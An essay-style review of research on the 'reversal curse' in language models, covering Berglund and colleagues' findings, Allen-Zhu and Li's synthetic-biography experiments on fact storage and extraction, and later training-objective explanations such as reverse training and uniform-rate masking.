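The authors did not make the two-hop prediction themselves. The further failures they proposed to look for all involved other kinds of relation: spatial ones, groups of several people, and logical implications. (Their example of the last, from "X implies Y" to "Not X implies not Y", is not a valid inference. They presumably meant "not Y implies not X".)

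### Was it obvious?

Reactions to the paper were divided. One commenter on LessWrong thought from the title alone that the result was pretty obvious. Another "would have confidently predicted the opposite result for the largest models", reasoning that they compress facts into abstractions they can express in many ways. Before publication, one of the authors asked a number of AI researchers about the question, and many were surprised by the answer. Owain Evans, who led the project, told Marcus that some people had thought models "couldn't have such a basic limitation".

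In a thread on 24 September, Neel Nanda, who studies the internal workings of neural networks, gave the most detailed argument that the result was unsurprising. When the model reads "Cruise", an attention head supplies the information that the previous token was "Tom". A feed-forward neuron that responds to this combination then promotes "Mary" as the next token, followed by "Lee" and "Pfeiffer". Going from "Mary Lee Pfeiffer" to "Tom Cruise" would take a separate association stored in other weights, and training on the first order sends no signal to those weights. Nanda could not think of any way to fix this and described the failure as language models working as intended.

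The thread came three days after the paper and cites no earlier statement by Nanda that models would fail in this way. But its main idea was older. Geva and colleagues had described feed-forward layers as lookup tables in 2020, so one could have reached the explanation without knowing about the reversal curse, which counts in its favor. However, the surprised commenter's view of facts as abstractions was also available beforehand, and it suggested the opposite. Nobody had shown which view was right for facts that a model learns by ordinary training. The lookup explanation was also partly conjecture at the level of single neurons. Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2023) tried to reverse-engineer factual recall neuron by neuron that December in *Fact Finding*, and a commenter who praised the work noted that they had not managed to understand the memorization mechanistically.

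In *Is the Reversal Curse a generalization problem?*, a blog post from October 2023, James Betker also said he had not been very surprised, though he too was writing after the result was published. He treats recall as a lookup that depends on context. In his account, "Tom Cruise" appears so often in the training data that it is useful for the model to attach many facts to the name, while "Mary Lee Pfeiffer" is too rare to be worth the capacity.

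Those who had put something in writing have the best claim to have expected the reversal curse. Meng and colleagues had listed one-way edits as a limitation of ROME, and Thibodeau had guessed that a single fact might be several facts in a transformer. One LessWrong commenter had been wondering about the phenomenon since reading the ROME paper. The others may well have found the result unsurprising, but we can't check what they would have said a week earlier.

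Nanda's account, like that of Grosse and colleagues, also implies that models will have trouble with two-hop questions, because the bridge entity appears too late in the network to trigger the lookup of the second fact. Nanda does not mention this implication in the thread.

In the discussion, a commenter asked why nobody had reversed the text during training and expected this to fix the problem. One of the authors agreed that it probably would. An author also expected models like BERT to escape the curse, as the 2020 result of Kassner and colleagues had suggested. Both forecasts involve a change in training that should turn failure into success, but nearly every explanation based on direction would predict the same.

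Some commenters also tried to work around the failure. GPT-4 usually named Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son if the prompt told it to first list celebrities and their mothers. Once the model has written "Tom Cruise", it can answer the forward question of who his mother is and recognize the match. These informal trials suggest that the model had the fact but could not retrieve it from the mother's name alone.

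### Objections to the experiments

Many readers objected that "A is B" does not always imply "B is A". When the linguistics blog Language Log reported the findings of Berglund and colleagues, one reader pointed out that Socrates is a man, but a man is not necessarily Socrates, so a model might be right to be cautious. Others replied that "the composer of Abyssal Melodies", one of the paper's invented descriptions, can refer to only one person because it begins with "the". The paper's original example about a real person was less clear. It called Olaf Scholz the ninth chancellor of Germany, but a reader who counted from 1871 got Friedrich Ebert instead. The version published at the ICLR conference in 2024 uses Valentina Tereshkova, the first woman in space.

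A better reply is that caution would not produce these numbers, because a model unsure whether a relation could be reversed should still give the right name a somewhat higher probability than a random one. Even "A mothered B", which does not imply "B mothered A", is a reason to expect A in other sentences about B. Later experiments separated word order from meaning more directly. *Mitigating Reversal Curse in Large Language Models via Semantic-aware Permutation Training* (2024) trained models on child-parent facts and varied both the order of the names and the word for the relation. Accuracy was much higher when the order of the names matched training, while the choice between "child" and "father" or "mother" hardly mattered. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) likewise found, in controlled tests, that a failure to understand inverse relations does not cause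 the curse.

Another objection is that people write about Tom Cruise far more often than about his mother, and several women may share her name, so a model has little reason to link the name to him. Berglund and colleagues partly agree, since they hypothesize that the training data rarely put the parent first. But a rare name and a rare word order are different explanations, and the celebrity experiment cannot distinguish between them. The first experiment can, because every fact presented in only one order had the same number of paraphrases, whether the name came first or last.

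The table shows that the failures can't be explained in general by names being harder to produce than descriptions. The same model produced names 96.7% of the time when they had come last in training, and it failed to produce descriptions when they had come first. Among the celebrities, this explanation would predict that the reverse query is easier, because it asks for the famous name while the forward query asks for the obscure one.

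The last doubt was about fine-tuning. One commenter expected order to matter less, and perhaps not at all, if the facts were in a strong model's original training data. The authors cited the influence estimates, which concerned original training, and the celebrity results for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Neither is a direct test, so this reply was weaker than the others. In a reported counterexample, someone fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on invented facts about Tom Cruise and found that it could sometimes produce his name from a fact, but this did not work with an invented name. One of the authors replied that, with only one person in the training data, the model might simply have become more likely to say "Tom Cruise" whatever the question. The doubts continued into November, when *Is the Reversal Curse Real?* (Mayne, 2023) described the curse as an apparent failure.

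### Backward recall in people

People also find it harder to recall things backward. Most can recite the alphabet much faster forward than in reverse, and psychologists have found a similar difference in experiments with lists. Li and Lewandowsky reported in 1995 that changing the visual and spatial features of the study material affected backward recall but not forward recall, which suggests that the two rely on different processes. Berglund and colleagues cite this work but know of no human effect as stark as a drop to zero. They also mention research in which other primates often failed to apply what they had learned about a sequence to the reverse order.

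One weakness of the comparison with lists is that repeating digits backward a few seconds after hearing them uses short-term memory. The nearest equivalent in a language model is its context, where reversal works. Long-term memory for facts is the better match. In Betker's example, many people can picture an actor's face from the name but cannot recall the name from the face.

One of the authors speculated on LessWrong that people also learn in one direction, but practice the other without noticing. Someone learning Spanish repeats "casa, house, casa, house", which contains both orders. If so, people might have the same limitation as models and overcome it through rehearsal. Marcus argues that human mistakes don't excuse a model's, since nobody would accept a calculator that made mistakes just because people make them. His point is fair as a standard for machines, but it doesn't address what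 causes the reversal curse.

A commenter suggested a test that would ask one large group of people who Tom Cruise's mother is and another who Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is. Some commenters expected people to show the same asymmetry as GPT-4. Another expected the opposite, because many people would recognize the mother's name but could not recall it.

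## September 2023: experiments on how biographies are stored, extracted and manipulated

Berglund and colleagues had added their invented facts to models that were already trained, which left open whether order would matter as much for facts in a model's original training data. Zeyuan Allen-Zhu of Meta and Yuanzhi Li of the Mohamed bin Zayed University of AI avoided this problem by training small models from scratch on invented biographies. Part 3.1 of their paper series *Physics of Language Models* (2023) covers when a model can answer direct questions about text it has memorized. Part 3.2 covers simple operations on facts the model can already recall.

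Both papers are dated 18 September 2023, and Allen-Zhu and Li had presented the work inside Meta on 19 July. Part 3.2 probably came out slightly after the paper by Berglund and colleagues, since it mentions the reversal curse as a concurrent finding. Neither group seems to have built on the other's results.

### Memorized but out of reach

Each of the 100,000 invented people had a unique name and six attributes: date of birth, birth city, university, major, employer and work city. Allen-Zhu and Li drew the first five at random and independently, so knowing a person's university didn't help predict their employer. The work city was always the location of the employer's headquarters. A biography had one sentence for each attribute, with wording drawn from about fifty templates. In the basic dataset, each person had one biography, the attributes always came in the same order, and the name appeared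 only in the first sentence ("Anya Briar Forger was born on October 2, 1996").

Allen-Zhu and Li's main model was a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters. They trained it on the biographies hundreds of times over, until it could predict the first token of each attribute with over 99% accuracy. They then fine-tuned it on questions about half the people, such as "What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?", and tested it on the same questions about the other half, whose biographies had also been in the training data.

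The model answered 9.7% of the test questions correctly, an average raised by its 33% score on dates of birth, which came straight after the name. It averaged about 5% on the other five attributes. Always guessing New York would have scored 13.7% on one of these, the work city. A model more than five times as large, trained on each biography 1,350 times, also did badly.

The result changed completely when the same facts appeared in more varied text:

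| Biographies in training | Correct answers about the test half |
|---|---|
| One per person, fixed order | 9.7% |
| One per person, sentences shuffled | 4.4% |
| Five per person, new wording each time, fixed order | 41% |
| Five per person, same sentences in different orders | 70% |
| Five per person, new wording and shuffled | 96.6% |

Replacing the pronouns with the person's full name also helped. These results fit the earlier chatbot experiments in *Taken out of context*, where GPT-3 could act on a description only if it had trained on many paraphrases. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025), by a different team, adapts the same biographies and also treats varied wording as crucial.

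### Where the model puts an attribute

Allen-Zhu and Li explain the difference by where training stores a fact. On this storage-format account, a model can answer a direct question about an attribute only if training attached the attribute to the person's name. A model trained on one fixed biography per person does not need that link. By the time it has to predict the employer, the text has already given the date of birth, birth city, university and major, which together identify the person as well as the name does. The model may have learned that someone with that birthday who went to MIT works for Meta, which is enough to reproduce the biography but not to answer a question that gives only a name.

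They looked for evidence by probing, which means training a simple classifier to read a piece of information from a network's internal state. Their first method, position-based probing, works as follows:

1. They freeze the trained model and run a biography through it.
2. They record the last layer's internal state at six positions, each just before one of the attributes.
3. They train a linear classifier to predict each attribute from each state. The classifier gives every possible answer a score, which is a weighted sum of the numbers in the state, and picks the highest. They also allow a small adjustment to the model's input layer.
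4. They check how early in the biography the classifier can predict an attribute that the text has not mentioned yet.

With one fixed biography per person, the classifier predicted the employer correctly about 2% of the time until the position just before the employer's name, where accuracy jumped to nearly 100%. Always guessing the most common employer would have scored 1.5%. With five reworded and shuffled biographies per person, accuracy was close to 100% for all six attributes at the first position, before any of them had appeared in the text.

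The late jump may instead have occurred because the model had tied the employer to the name all along, but retrieved it only when a phrase like "had a professional role at" called for an employer. Allen-Zhu and Li noticed that accuracy could rise after such phrases. In a more direct test, they grouped the six sentences into three pairs and shuffled the pairs, but kept the order within each pair, so that the university, for example, always came before the major. The classifier became much better at predicting the second attribute of a pair once the first had appeared, as one would expect if the model had attached the major partly to the university and not only to the name.

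The second method, query-based probing, gives the model a text containing only a person's full name instead of a biography. A linear classifier then tries to predict the six attributes from the last layer's state at the end of that text. Across datasets that varied the biographies in different ways, the classifier's accuracy closely tracked the fine-tuned model's accuracy on questions. This match explains less than it seems to, because both tests train a system to get from a bare name to an attribute. But it does rule out the possibility that the attributes were already available at the name and the model failed only in processing the questions.

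### Questions, celebrities and masked words

Models could sometimes answer questions about people even when each person had only one biography in the training data. Allen-Zhu and Li also tried mixed training, in which the model learned simultaneously from everyone's biographies and from questions about half the people. It then correctly answered 86.6% of the questions about the other half. The model first learned the answers for the people whose questions it saw, and only later learned to connect such answers with biographies. Allen-Zhu and Li compare this to a student who studies to pass the test.

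Zhang, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Fact Recall in Language Models*, repeated the comparison in three models with 2.8 to 4 billion parameters. Mixed training beat two-stage training by over 38 percentage points, even though both sets of models had memorized the biographies equally well. Recall succeeded when the question and the biography produced similar internal states just before the model retrieved the attribute. For one attribute, 76% of cases passed the similarity threshold after mixed training, compared with 20% after two-stage training. This slightly shifts the emphasis of the storage-format account from whether the fact is stored at the name to whether the question produces an internal state similar to the one the biography produces.

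Allen-Zhu and Li also added 100,000 "celebrities" to the training data, each with five reworded and shuffled biographies, and fine-tuned the model only on questions about the celebrities. Accuracy on the original people rose from 4.4% to 86.8%, although their biographies had not changed. Adding a general corpus of English instead of the celebrities did not help. Probing confirmed that, with the celebrities added, the original people's attributes were more closely tied to their names. So how a model stores a fact does not depend only on the fact's form in the training text. The account needs the further assumption that a model which often has to link attributes to names will do so even where a particular text does not require it.

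The storage failure also occurs in models that don't read from left to right. Allen-Zhu and Li converted their GPT-2 into a masked model like BERT and trained it for twice as long. It did well on dates of birth and majors but struggled with the other attributes, no matter how varied the biographies were. They explain that the model links a masked word to whichever visible word predicts it best. A birth city such as Bellevue is easier to guess from the state abbreviation next to it than from the person's name. The month, day and year of a birthday don't predict one another, so the model has to use the name. This result is compatible with Kassner and colleagues getting BERT to reverse facts, because the questions here all ran forward.

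Allen-Zhu and Li concluded that fine-tuning may never be able to extract a fact that a model has memorized only word for word. Wu, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Rote Learning Considered Useful*, later found a case where very little fine-tuning was enough. They made models memorize pairs of names joined by a meaningless token, then trained them on ordinary questions about some of the pairs. For one relation, training on a single pair with a single question wording brought accuracy on new wordings to about 75%. But only the meaningless token separated the name from the answer in these texts, so no other attributes could take over the name's role. The result therefore limits the claim about word-for-word memorization but not the storage-format account. The 33% for birthdays was earlier evidence for the same limit.

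### Operations on facts the model can recall

For the second paper, Allen-Zhu and Li began with models trained on five reworded, shuffled biographies per person. These models could state nearly every birth date and 98% of majors, so if one failed at a further task, the cause would not be poor storage of the whole attribute.

A model could easily retrieve two attributes at once if it could retrieve each alone. But the order of the answer mattered when the training biographies listed attributes in a fixed order. If the employer always came before the work city, the model could give both by naming the employer first, but did much worse if it had to start with the city. This follows directly from the storage-format account, because the work city depends entirely on the employer, so learning to attach it to the person's name would have helped the model little.

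In tests of partial retrieval, a model that could give a person's full date of birth often could not give the year alone. The biographies used the American format, as in "October 2, 1996", so the model had always read the month and day before it had to predict the year. Allen-Zhu and Li treat this failure as early evidence that a model must write out intermediate steps. But the storage-format account also explains it, because shuffling the sentences never changed the order within the date. The year was still like an attribute in a biography whose sentences stay in a fixed order. If this account is right, training on a mixture of date formats should let the model give the year alone.

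Classification and comparison are harder for the account to explain. Allen-Zhu and Li, for example, asked a model whether a person was born in an even-numbered month. The month comes first in the date, and the model could retrieve it almost perfectly. In principle, a dozen examples would be enough to learn which months are even. But the model's accuracy on new people was only 60.4% after 2,500 training examples, 75.9% after 10,000, and 95.3% after 50,000.

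They also gave each of the 100 majors an arbitrary "luckiness" number from 0 to 99, and asked about remainders, rankings and differences. In a second version of the training, half the examples first stated the relevant attribute and then gave the answer, which is a short chain of thought. These are the results after training on 50,000 people:

| Task | Guessing | Direct answer | Attribute written first |
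|---|---|---|---|
| Is the birth month even? | 50.0% | 95.3% | 99.5% |
| Which of two birth months is later? | 54.2% | 85.6% | 99.0% |
| What is the major's number? | 1.0% | 91.7% | 99.0% |
| What is the remainder when that number is divided by 5? | 20.0% | 31.6% | 99.3% |
| Which of two majors is luckier? | 50.5% | 53.9% | 99.6% |
| By how much? | 1.0% | 1.1% | 98.4% |

A larger experiment used 5 million people and a model 5.5 times the size. Allen-Zhu and Li write that the model barely beat guessing at ranking majors even after 2.5 million examples. Their detailed results, however, show 69.7% accuracy, which is low for so much training but above the 50.5% expected from guessing. On the subtraction task, the model stayed at chance, with 1.2% correct against 1.0% for guessing. Writing out the majors first raised its accuracy to 78.9%.

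Chain of thought helped because it let the model name the month first and then judge whether it was even. If the model names the right month with probability h, always judges that month correctly, and guesses when it names the wrong one, its accuracy should be h + (1 − h)/2. After 10,000 examples h was 0.91, which gives an accuracy of 95.5%, and the measured accuracy was 94.2%. So the model had learned which months are even and could apply the rule to a month it had written down. The same examples improved the accuracy of direct answers much less, from 75.9% to 80.3%.

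Deciding whether someone's birth month is even is structured like a two-hop question, with the month as the bridge entity. The failure therefore resembles the one that Press and colleagues had reported in GPT-3 a year earlier, except that here the experimenters knew all of the model's training data. Allen-Zhu and Li note that GPT-4 could tell whether the sum of two small numbers in the prompt was even without writing down the sum, so the failure is not a general inability to work something out silently.

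GPT-4 had similar trouble with real people. Allen-Zhu and Li chose people from Wikipedia whose birth dates GPT-4 could state 99% of the time, then asked it whether one person was born before another, requiring an immediate yes or no. It was right for 71.1% of pairs born between 1900 and 1950, but for only 52.3% of pairs born between 1900 and 1910, slightly below the 54.5% expected from guessing. Some pairs in the wider range may not have required exact dates, since a rough sense of someone's era is enough to order people born decades apart.

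### Searching for a person

Inverse search asks for a person's name from their attributes, and every biography had introduced the person before the attributes. Some of these queries are ambiguous because several people may share a birthday, so Allen-Zhu and Li also asked easier questions. The easiest gave all six attributes and asked only for a first name. Accuracy was near zero under every variation of wording and order, and larger models trained on more people did no better.

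In mixed training, the model learned the biographies alongside questions about half the people. After training on forward questions, which test extraction, it could answer most of them about the other half, but after training on reverse questions about the same number of people, 50,000, it could answer almost none about the rest. Berglund and colleagues had also found that training on thirty facts in both orders did not teach a model to reverse others, but that failure might have been due to the small number of facts.

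Accuracy on inverse search did improve when the name first appeared after some of the attributes. In some datasets, the biography began with "The person was born on October 2, 1996" and gave the name only in the second or third sentence, or at the end. However, the questions then followed the order of training instead of reversing it. Inverse search still failed in the datasets that repeated the full name in every sentence, even though the name also came after several attributes there. This is probably because the model could copy the name from the sentence before, so it could predict the name without learning which attributes went with it.

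Allen-Zhu and Li also tested commercial models between June and September 2023. They gave GPT-4 a sentence from *Pride and Prejudice* and asked for the sentence before or after it. GPT-4 produced the next sentence 65.9% of the time and the preceding sentence 0.8% of the time. This test avoids two objections to Berglund and colleagues' celebrity experiment. Both sentences appear in the same copies of the book, so neither is rarer in the training data. A sentence in the middle of a novel also has exactly one predecessor, so there is no logical reason for a model to decline to answer.

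Allen-Zhu and Li got a different result when they tested GPT-4 on the Bible, where it could often find the preceding verse. It could recall the verse's number, subtract one and recall the verse with the new number. Both steps can use forward recall, because verse numbers appear sometimes before the text and sometimes after it. Allen-Zhu and Li therefore suggest adding line numbers to training documents.

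They also wrote that no training method would make inverse search work unless the training data contained the facts in reverse. That claim now looks slightly too strong. Wu and colleagues had a model memorize first and attach a meaning afterwards. For one relation, this raised accuracy on reverse queries from 0 to 26% on facts the model had not practiced in reverse, compared with 1% for ordinary fine-tuning.

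### What storage can explain

The storage-format account explains failed extraction well. It also explains the effect of answer order and, with no new assumption, the missing birth year. It seems at first to explain the failure of inverse search too. If the model stores all of Anya Forger's attributes at her name, it cannot retrieve them from a question that does not mention her name.

This explanation is incomplete. A model could store her employer at her name and also store her name at her combination of attributes. Explaining why it does only the first requires another premise, that left-to-right training never required it to predict her name from those attributes. But that premise already implies the reversal curse without the claim about storage. If poor storage were the cause, the changes that raised extraction from 9.7% to 96.6% should also have improved inverse search, but they had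 no visible effect on it.

Later work on other kinds of models supports this separation. Jeon, Shin and colleagues (2026) note in *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* that masked diffusion models, which learn to fill in missing words anywhere in a text, show the reversal curse much less. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) found that masked training helps with reversal only if it makes the model predict the entity that the reverse query asks for. Even then, the forward and reverse versions of a fact looked more like two separate entries than a single shared entry.

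Classification requires a different additional premise. The premise about left-to-right training does not help, because both steps run forward, from the name to the month and from the month to "even". Good storage does not determine whether classification succeeds, because a linear classifier may be able to pick out each month from the model's internal state and still be unable to separate the even months from the odd ones. If the twelve states lay in order around a circle, for example, a straight line could separate any one month from the rest, but no straight line could separate the even months from the odd ones. With enough dimensions, the states could also be arranged so that a linear classifier could separate any grouping of months. The probes measured only whether the month could be identified, not which of these arrangements the model used.

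This may explain why the model was better at giving a major's number than that number's remainder when divided by 5. Giving the number only attaches a new label to each major, whereas giving the remainder requires putting twenty unrelated majors under one label. Grosse and colleagues had proposed in August that the model arrives at an answer in its upper layers. This is also a reason to expect trouble with classification, since too few layers may be left for a second step, but it does not by itself explain why numbers were so much easier than remainders. These explanations depend on geometry or depth, and no longer on whether the fact is stored at the name.

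### Whether simultaneous results can count as predictions

All these experiments were published at about the same time as the explanation meant to account for them, so none of them counts as a prediction under the temporal test. Testing the model on new people shows that it had not memorized the answers, but Allen-Zhu and Li may still have revised their explanation after seeing the scores.

Dismissing the whole set for that reason would be too strict. On Worrall's later view, the test is whether one could have reached the explanation without the result in question. One can derive the account from the extraction scores and the probes alone, and then work out that a model trained on a fixed order should have trouble giving the work city before the employer. If the order of the answer had made no difference, that would have counted against the account. The celebrity result supports the account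 less, because the account had to be extended to explain it. The results on inverse search and classification don't support it at all, since it would have been equally compatible with the models succeeding at both.

*Hubble* (2025), a set of language models built for research on memorization, provided a better test two years later. It includes models trained on ordinary text with biographies inserted, some in their original wording and others paraphrased. When the researchers supplied every personal detail except one, the models trained on the original wording were better at filling in the missing detail. When they supplied only the name, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on paraphrases recovered personal details more accurately. The researchers called this surprising, but the storage-format account implies it, because on that account fixed wording ties a detail to the text around it,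 while varied wording ties it to the name. The account therefore has at least one successful prediction that preceded the evidence, but the prediction concerns knowledge extraction, the failure that the account was built to explain.

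## November 2023 to June 2024: explanations from the training objective

The storage-format account relied on the unexplained premise that left-to-right training never makes a model predict a person's name from the attributes that come after it. Between November 2023 and June 2024, three papers developed this premise into a separate explanation, the training-objective account. On this account, a model learns to predict only the parts of a text that training made it predict, and only from the parts it was given as input at the time. One way to test this is to keep the facts and their order the same but change what the model has to predict.

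### Filling in blanks

Lv, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Are We Falling in a Middle-Intelligence Trap?*, tried this with GLM, a language model trained to fill in blanks by restoring removed text token by token, using the words on both sides. They trained GLM on descriptions of the people Berglund and colleagues had invented, once by blank-filling and once by next-token prediction. They then gave it descriptions and asked for the names, which had always come before the descriptions in training. After blank-filling, a GLM with 2 billion parameters named the right person 88% of the time, and one with 10 billion did so 74% of the time. After next-token prediction, both scored 0%, as did two Llama models.

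The comparison between the two versions of GLM is more informative than the one with Llama, because GLM and Llama also differ in their original training. The same GLM network either failed completely or mostly succeeded, depending on how it had learned the new facts. But blank-filling changes both which tokens the model predicts and whether it can use text to the right of the blank.

Lv and colleagues then adapted blank-filling to Llama. During part of the fine-tuning, they hid 15% of the tokens and let Llama use the words on both sides to predict them. Accuracy on reverse queries rose from 0% to 68% for the smaller model and 71% for the larger one, and later adjustments brought the smaller one to about 80%. Llama still read from left to right when answering questions, so a model that reads in one direction can recall a fact in reverse if its training included the reverse prediction.

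It is unclear whether the explanation came before the result. In their introduction, Lv and colleagues say they noticed GLM's resilience and then attributed it to the training objective, but they later present the same comparison as a test of their hypothesis. Douglas and Magnus advise presuming accommodation in doubtful cases like this one, meaning that the explanation was fitted to a known result. Either way, one of Berglund's co-authors had already said publicly in September that models like BERT should escape the curse.

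That forecast was only half right. When the description had come first in training and the question gave the name, GLM reproduced the description exactly in at most 1.67% of cases, even after blank-filling. Lv and colleagues suggested that this task is harder because one person can fit many descriptions. But each person in their data had only one description, and the same models described people well when the name had come first. They noticed this problem and answered that models rely heavily on memorization, which nearly restates the result.

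### Reversing the text in chunks

Another approach keeps next-token prediction but changes the training text. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on every text twice, once as written and once reversed. They reversed the text in several ways. Reversing it word by word turns a sentence that ends with "to Mary Lee Pfeiffer" into one that starts with "Pfeiffer Lee Mary to". A second method reverses the words but keeps each name intact, and a third cuts the text into random chunks and reverses only the order of the chunks.

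They first tested this on 10,000 pairs of made-up names. The models saw every pair in forward order and half of them in reverse order too, and then had to reverse the other half. Accuracy depended on how many words each name had:

| Training | Two words | Three words | Five words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text only | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Also reversed word by word | 95.8% | 16.9% | 2.0% |
| Also reversed in chunks of up to three words | 100% | 100% | 79.2% |
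| Also reversed with names intact | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The result was even clearer on Allen-Zhu and Li's biographies. Given all six attributes of a person, a model trained with word-by-word reversal produced the last name 99.3% of the time but never the full name. A model trained with reversal that kept names intact produced the full name 99.0% of the time, but the last name alone only 0.3% of the time. Both models had clearly linked the attributes to the person, but the first had learned to begin with the last name, while the second could produce the last name only after the first name.

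This pattern is hard to explain if training simply strengthens an association from one entity to another. Both kinds of reversed text put the attributes before the name, so on that view both should have helped with both questions. The training-objective account explains the pattern without further assumptions, because neither model had been trained to make the prediction it failed to make.

The length of the chunks also explains the failure that had puzzled Lv and colleagues. When Golovneva and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 1.4 billion parameters on the same invented people, it recalled a description from a name 10.7% of the time when chunks were limited to 5 tokens, 33.7% at 10, and 70.7% at 25. The number of descriptions per person was the same throughout, so the failure seems to have occurred because short chunks broke the descriptions up.

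Golovneva and colleagues also argued that a larger training set would not remove the reversal curse. By Zipf's law, a few items in the text are very common and a great many are rare, so many facts appear only once, and therefore in only one order. If each mention of a fact has a 20% chance of using the less common order, the chance that the fact never appears in that order is 80% with one mention and about 1% with twenty. Collecting more text makes some rare facts common, but it also adds new rare ones.

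The argument explains why the curse persists for rare facts and why people were slow to notice it for common ones. But it fits equally well with any explanation in which a model has to see a fact in both orders, so it does not identify the cause.

They also tried reversal in pretraining. They trained one model with 1.4 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens of ordinary text, and another on half as much text in both directions, keeping names intact in 5% of the reversed text. Given a parent and ten attempts to name the celebrity child, the reverse-trained model succeeded 10.4% of the time, up from 3.9% for the ordinary model, but both scores are low.

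### The factorization curse

In June 2024, researchers at Meta and MIT gave the account its most general form. Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024), in *The Factorization Curse*, start from the chain rule of probability, which allows one to calculate the probability of a text by predicting its tokens in any order. For two tokens,

p(x₁, x₂) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) = p(x₂) × p(x₁ | x₂).

Each way of splitting up the probability is a factorization. Left-to-right training teaches the model the two factors in the middle expression but not the two on the right.

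Suppose the training data contains only two texts, "Barrington Journey" and "Hawthorne Melodies", equally often, and each word is one token. A perfectly trained model gives "Barrington" a probability of ½ as the first word and "Journey" a probability of 1 after "Barrington". By the chain rule, the probability of "Barrington" given "Journey" must also be 1. But the network calculates its answer directly from the input "Journey" instead of deriving it from the other two probabilities, and nothing in training has made that answer correct.

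In this sense the model already contains the information it fails to output. One could recover the name by multiplying each candidate's probability as a first word by the probability of "Journey" after it, then choosing the candidate with the highest product. With thousands of candidates this is slow, and a model does not do it by itself.

A text of D tokens has D! possible prediction orders, or 120 for five tokens. Kitouni and colleagues say that a model suffers from the factorization curse if the product of its predicted probabilities in some other order differs from the product in the order it was trained on. Taken literally, this definition covers almost every network, since any difference counts. It also only describes the mismatch, which they explain with the further claim that learning to predict well in one order does not make a model predict well in another.

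The mathematics also does not fully match the reversal curse. The chain rule allows the words of a sentence to be predicted in a different order, but it does not change their positions. Predicting the missing name in "___ is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'" is therefore not quite the same task as continuing "The director of 'A Journey Through Time' is". Kitouni and colleagues assume that such differences are mostly irrelevant, but Jeon and colleagues later called the explanation incomplete because of them.

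### Two remedies that should fail, and one that should work

Kitouni and colleagues derived two negative predictions. The first is that training on text reversed token by token should not help when a name has several tokens. A model trained on reversed text learns to predict "Barrington" from the title, and then "Daphne" from the title and "Barrington". To answer a question in normal English, it has to predict "Daphne" from the title before "Barrington" has appeared, and neither the normal nor the reversed text trains it to do this.

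They also expected little from masking a fixed share of the tokens, as BERT's training does. If each token has a 15% chance of being hidden, a four-token name is completely hidden only about once in 2,000 times (0.15⁴). Otherwise, the model can guess the missing tokens from the visible ones. A model that has always seen 85% of a text may also do badly when it has to write a long answer from a short question.

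Their remedy is uniform-rate masking:

1. For each training text, pick a masking rate at random between 0 and 1.
2. Hide each token with that probability.
3. Train the model to predict the hidden tokens from the visible ones.

A four-token name now disappears completely one time in five on average, although sometimes most of the text disappears with it. For a text of two tokens, the objective averages to

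½[log p(x₁) + log p(x₂)] + ½[log p(x₁ | x₂) + log p(x₂ | x₁)],

which contains every factor from both orders of the chain rule. For longer texts, too, it is equivalent to averaging over all possible orders. Masked diffusion models learn in essentially this way.

### The tests

Kitouni and colleagues compared the objectives on three main tasks. The first used random keys and values, such as a two-token key paired with a two-token value. The second used biographies of 10,000 invented people, with questions that asked for a birth date given a full name, or the reverse. The third, WikiReversal, used Wikipedia passages and questions such as "Where was Agostino Magliani born?" and "Who was born in Laurino?" These are the percentages of correct answers:

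| Task and query | Left to right | Also reversed by token | Fixed-rate masking | Uniform-rate masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keys and values, forward | 100 | 100 | 21 | 100 |
| Keys and values, reverse | 0 | 0 | 22 | 100 |
| Biographies, forward | 100 | 100 | 8 | 100 |
| Biographies, reverse | 0 | 0 | 0 | 68 |
| Wikipedia, forward | 14 | not reported | 3.4 | 11 |
| Wikipedia, reverse | 4.3 | not reported | 2.7 | 7.9 |

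The zeros for token-by-token reversal fit the derivation, but the method does not always fail. Golovneva and colleagues had reached 95.8% on two-word names with the same kind of reversal. Their names shared words, so a model could perhaps learn from other pairs how to put a reversed name back in order. In the newer task every key had its own tokens, so the model could not learn the order this way. A model can therefore sometimes make a prediction it was not trained to make, if it was trained on similar examples.

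The paper's claim that simple bidirectional training does not solve the problem is too strong. Its models trained with fixed-rate masking could not answer forward queries either, so their results are weak evidence about reversal. Other experiments show that a fixed rate can work. Lv and colleagues had raised Llama's accuracy to about 70% with 15% masking, and in 2026 Coda-Forno and colleagues reached 86.4% on the invented celebrities with BERT at the same rate.

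The biography result is the most interesting because Golovneva and colleagues had tried the same kind of question, and even their models that could name a person from all six attributes scored 0% when given only a birth date. Their reversed biographies put the name after all the attributes, so the models always had the full set when predicting it. Uniform masking sometimes hides everything except the birth date, so the model gets practice at naming a person from that alone. Golovneva and colleagues also used ten times as many people, so more of them shared a birth date, but that alone should not reduce the score to zero.

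Kitouni and colleagues found that accuracy on reverse queries was still rising after 20,000 training steps, long after forward queries had reached 100%. They suggest that the model may rarely see the right combination of visible and hidden words. If so, the improvement requires much longer training, because the model has to learn many predictions that no one will use.

Another experiment tested whether the models had only learned to swap entities, as BERT had in a 2020 study by Kassner and colleagues. It used chains in which A leads to B and B leads to C, and asked the models what comes before or after B. A model that treated every relation as symmetric could not tell A from C. Models trained on text with the entities reversed, but with no marker to show the reversal, confused the two in 44% of cases. Adding a marker reduced this to zero, and models trained with uniform masking also answered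 every question correctly.

On Wikipedia, uniform masking gave the best reverse score, 7.9%, but a lower forward score than left-to-right training. The researchers also fine-tuned Mistral 7B, a much larger, pretrained model. It answered 21% of forward queries and 5.2% of reverse queries. Its reverse score was about the same as at the start of fine-tuning, so training on the passages had barely improved its reverse retrieval.

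### Finding a path

The last experiment, the one least like the reversal curse, uses a planning task from a 2024 paper by Bachmann and Nagarajan. The prompt describes a graph in which several paths lead out from one starting point, and names the end of one path. The model has to list the points on that path. Accuracy was 50% with left-to-right training, no better than choosing a path at random, and 100% with uniform masking.

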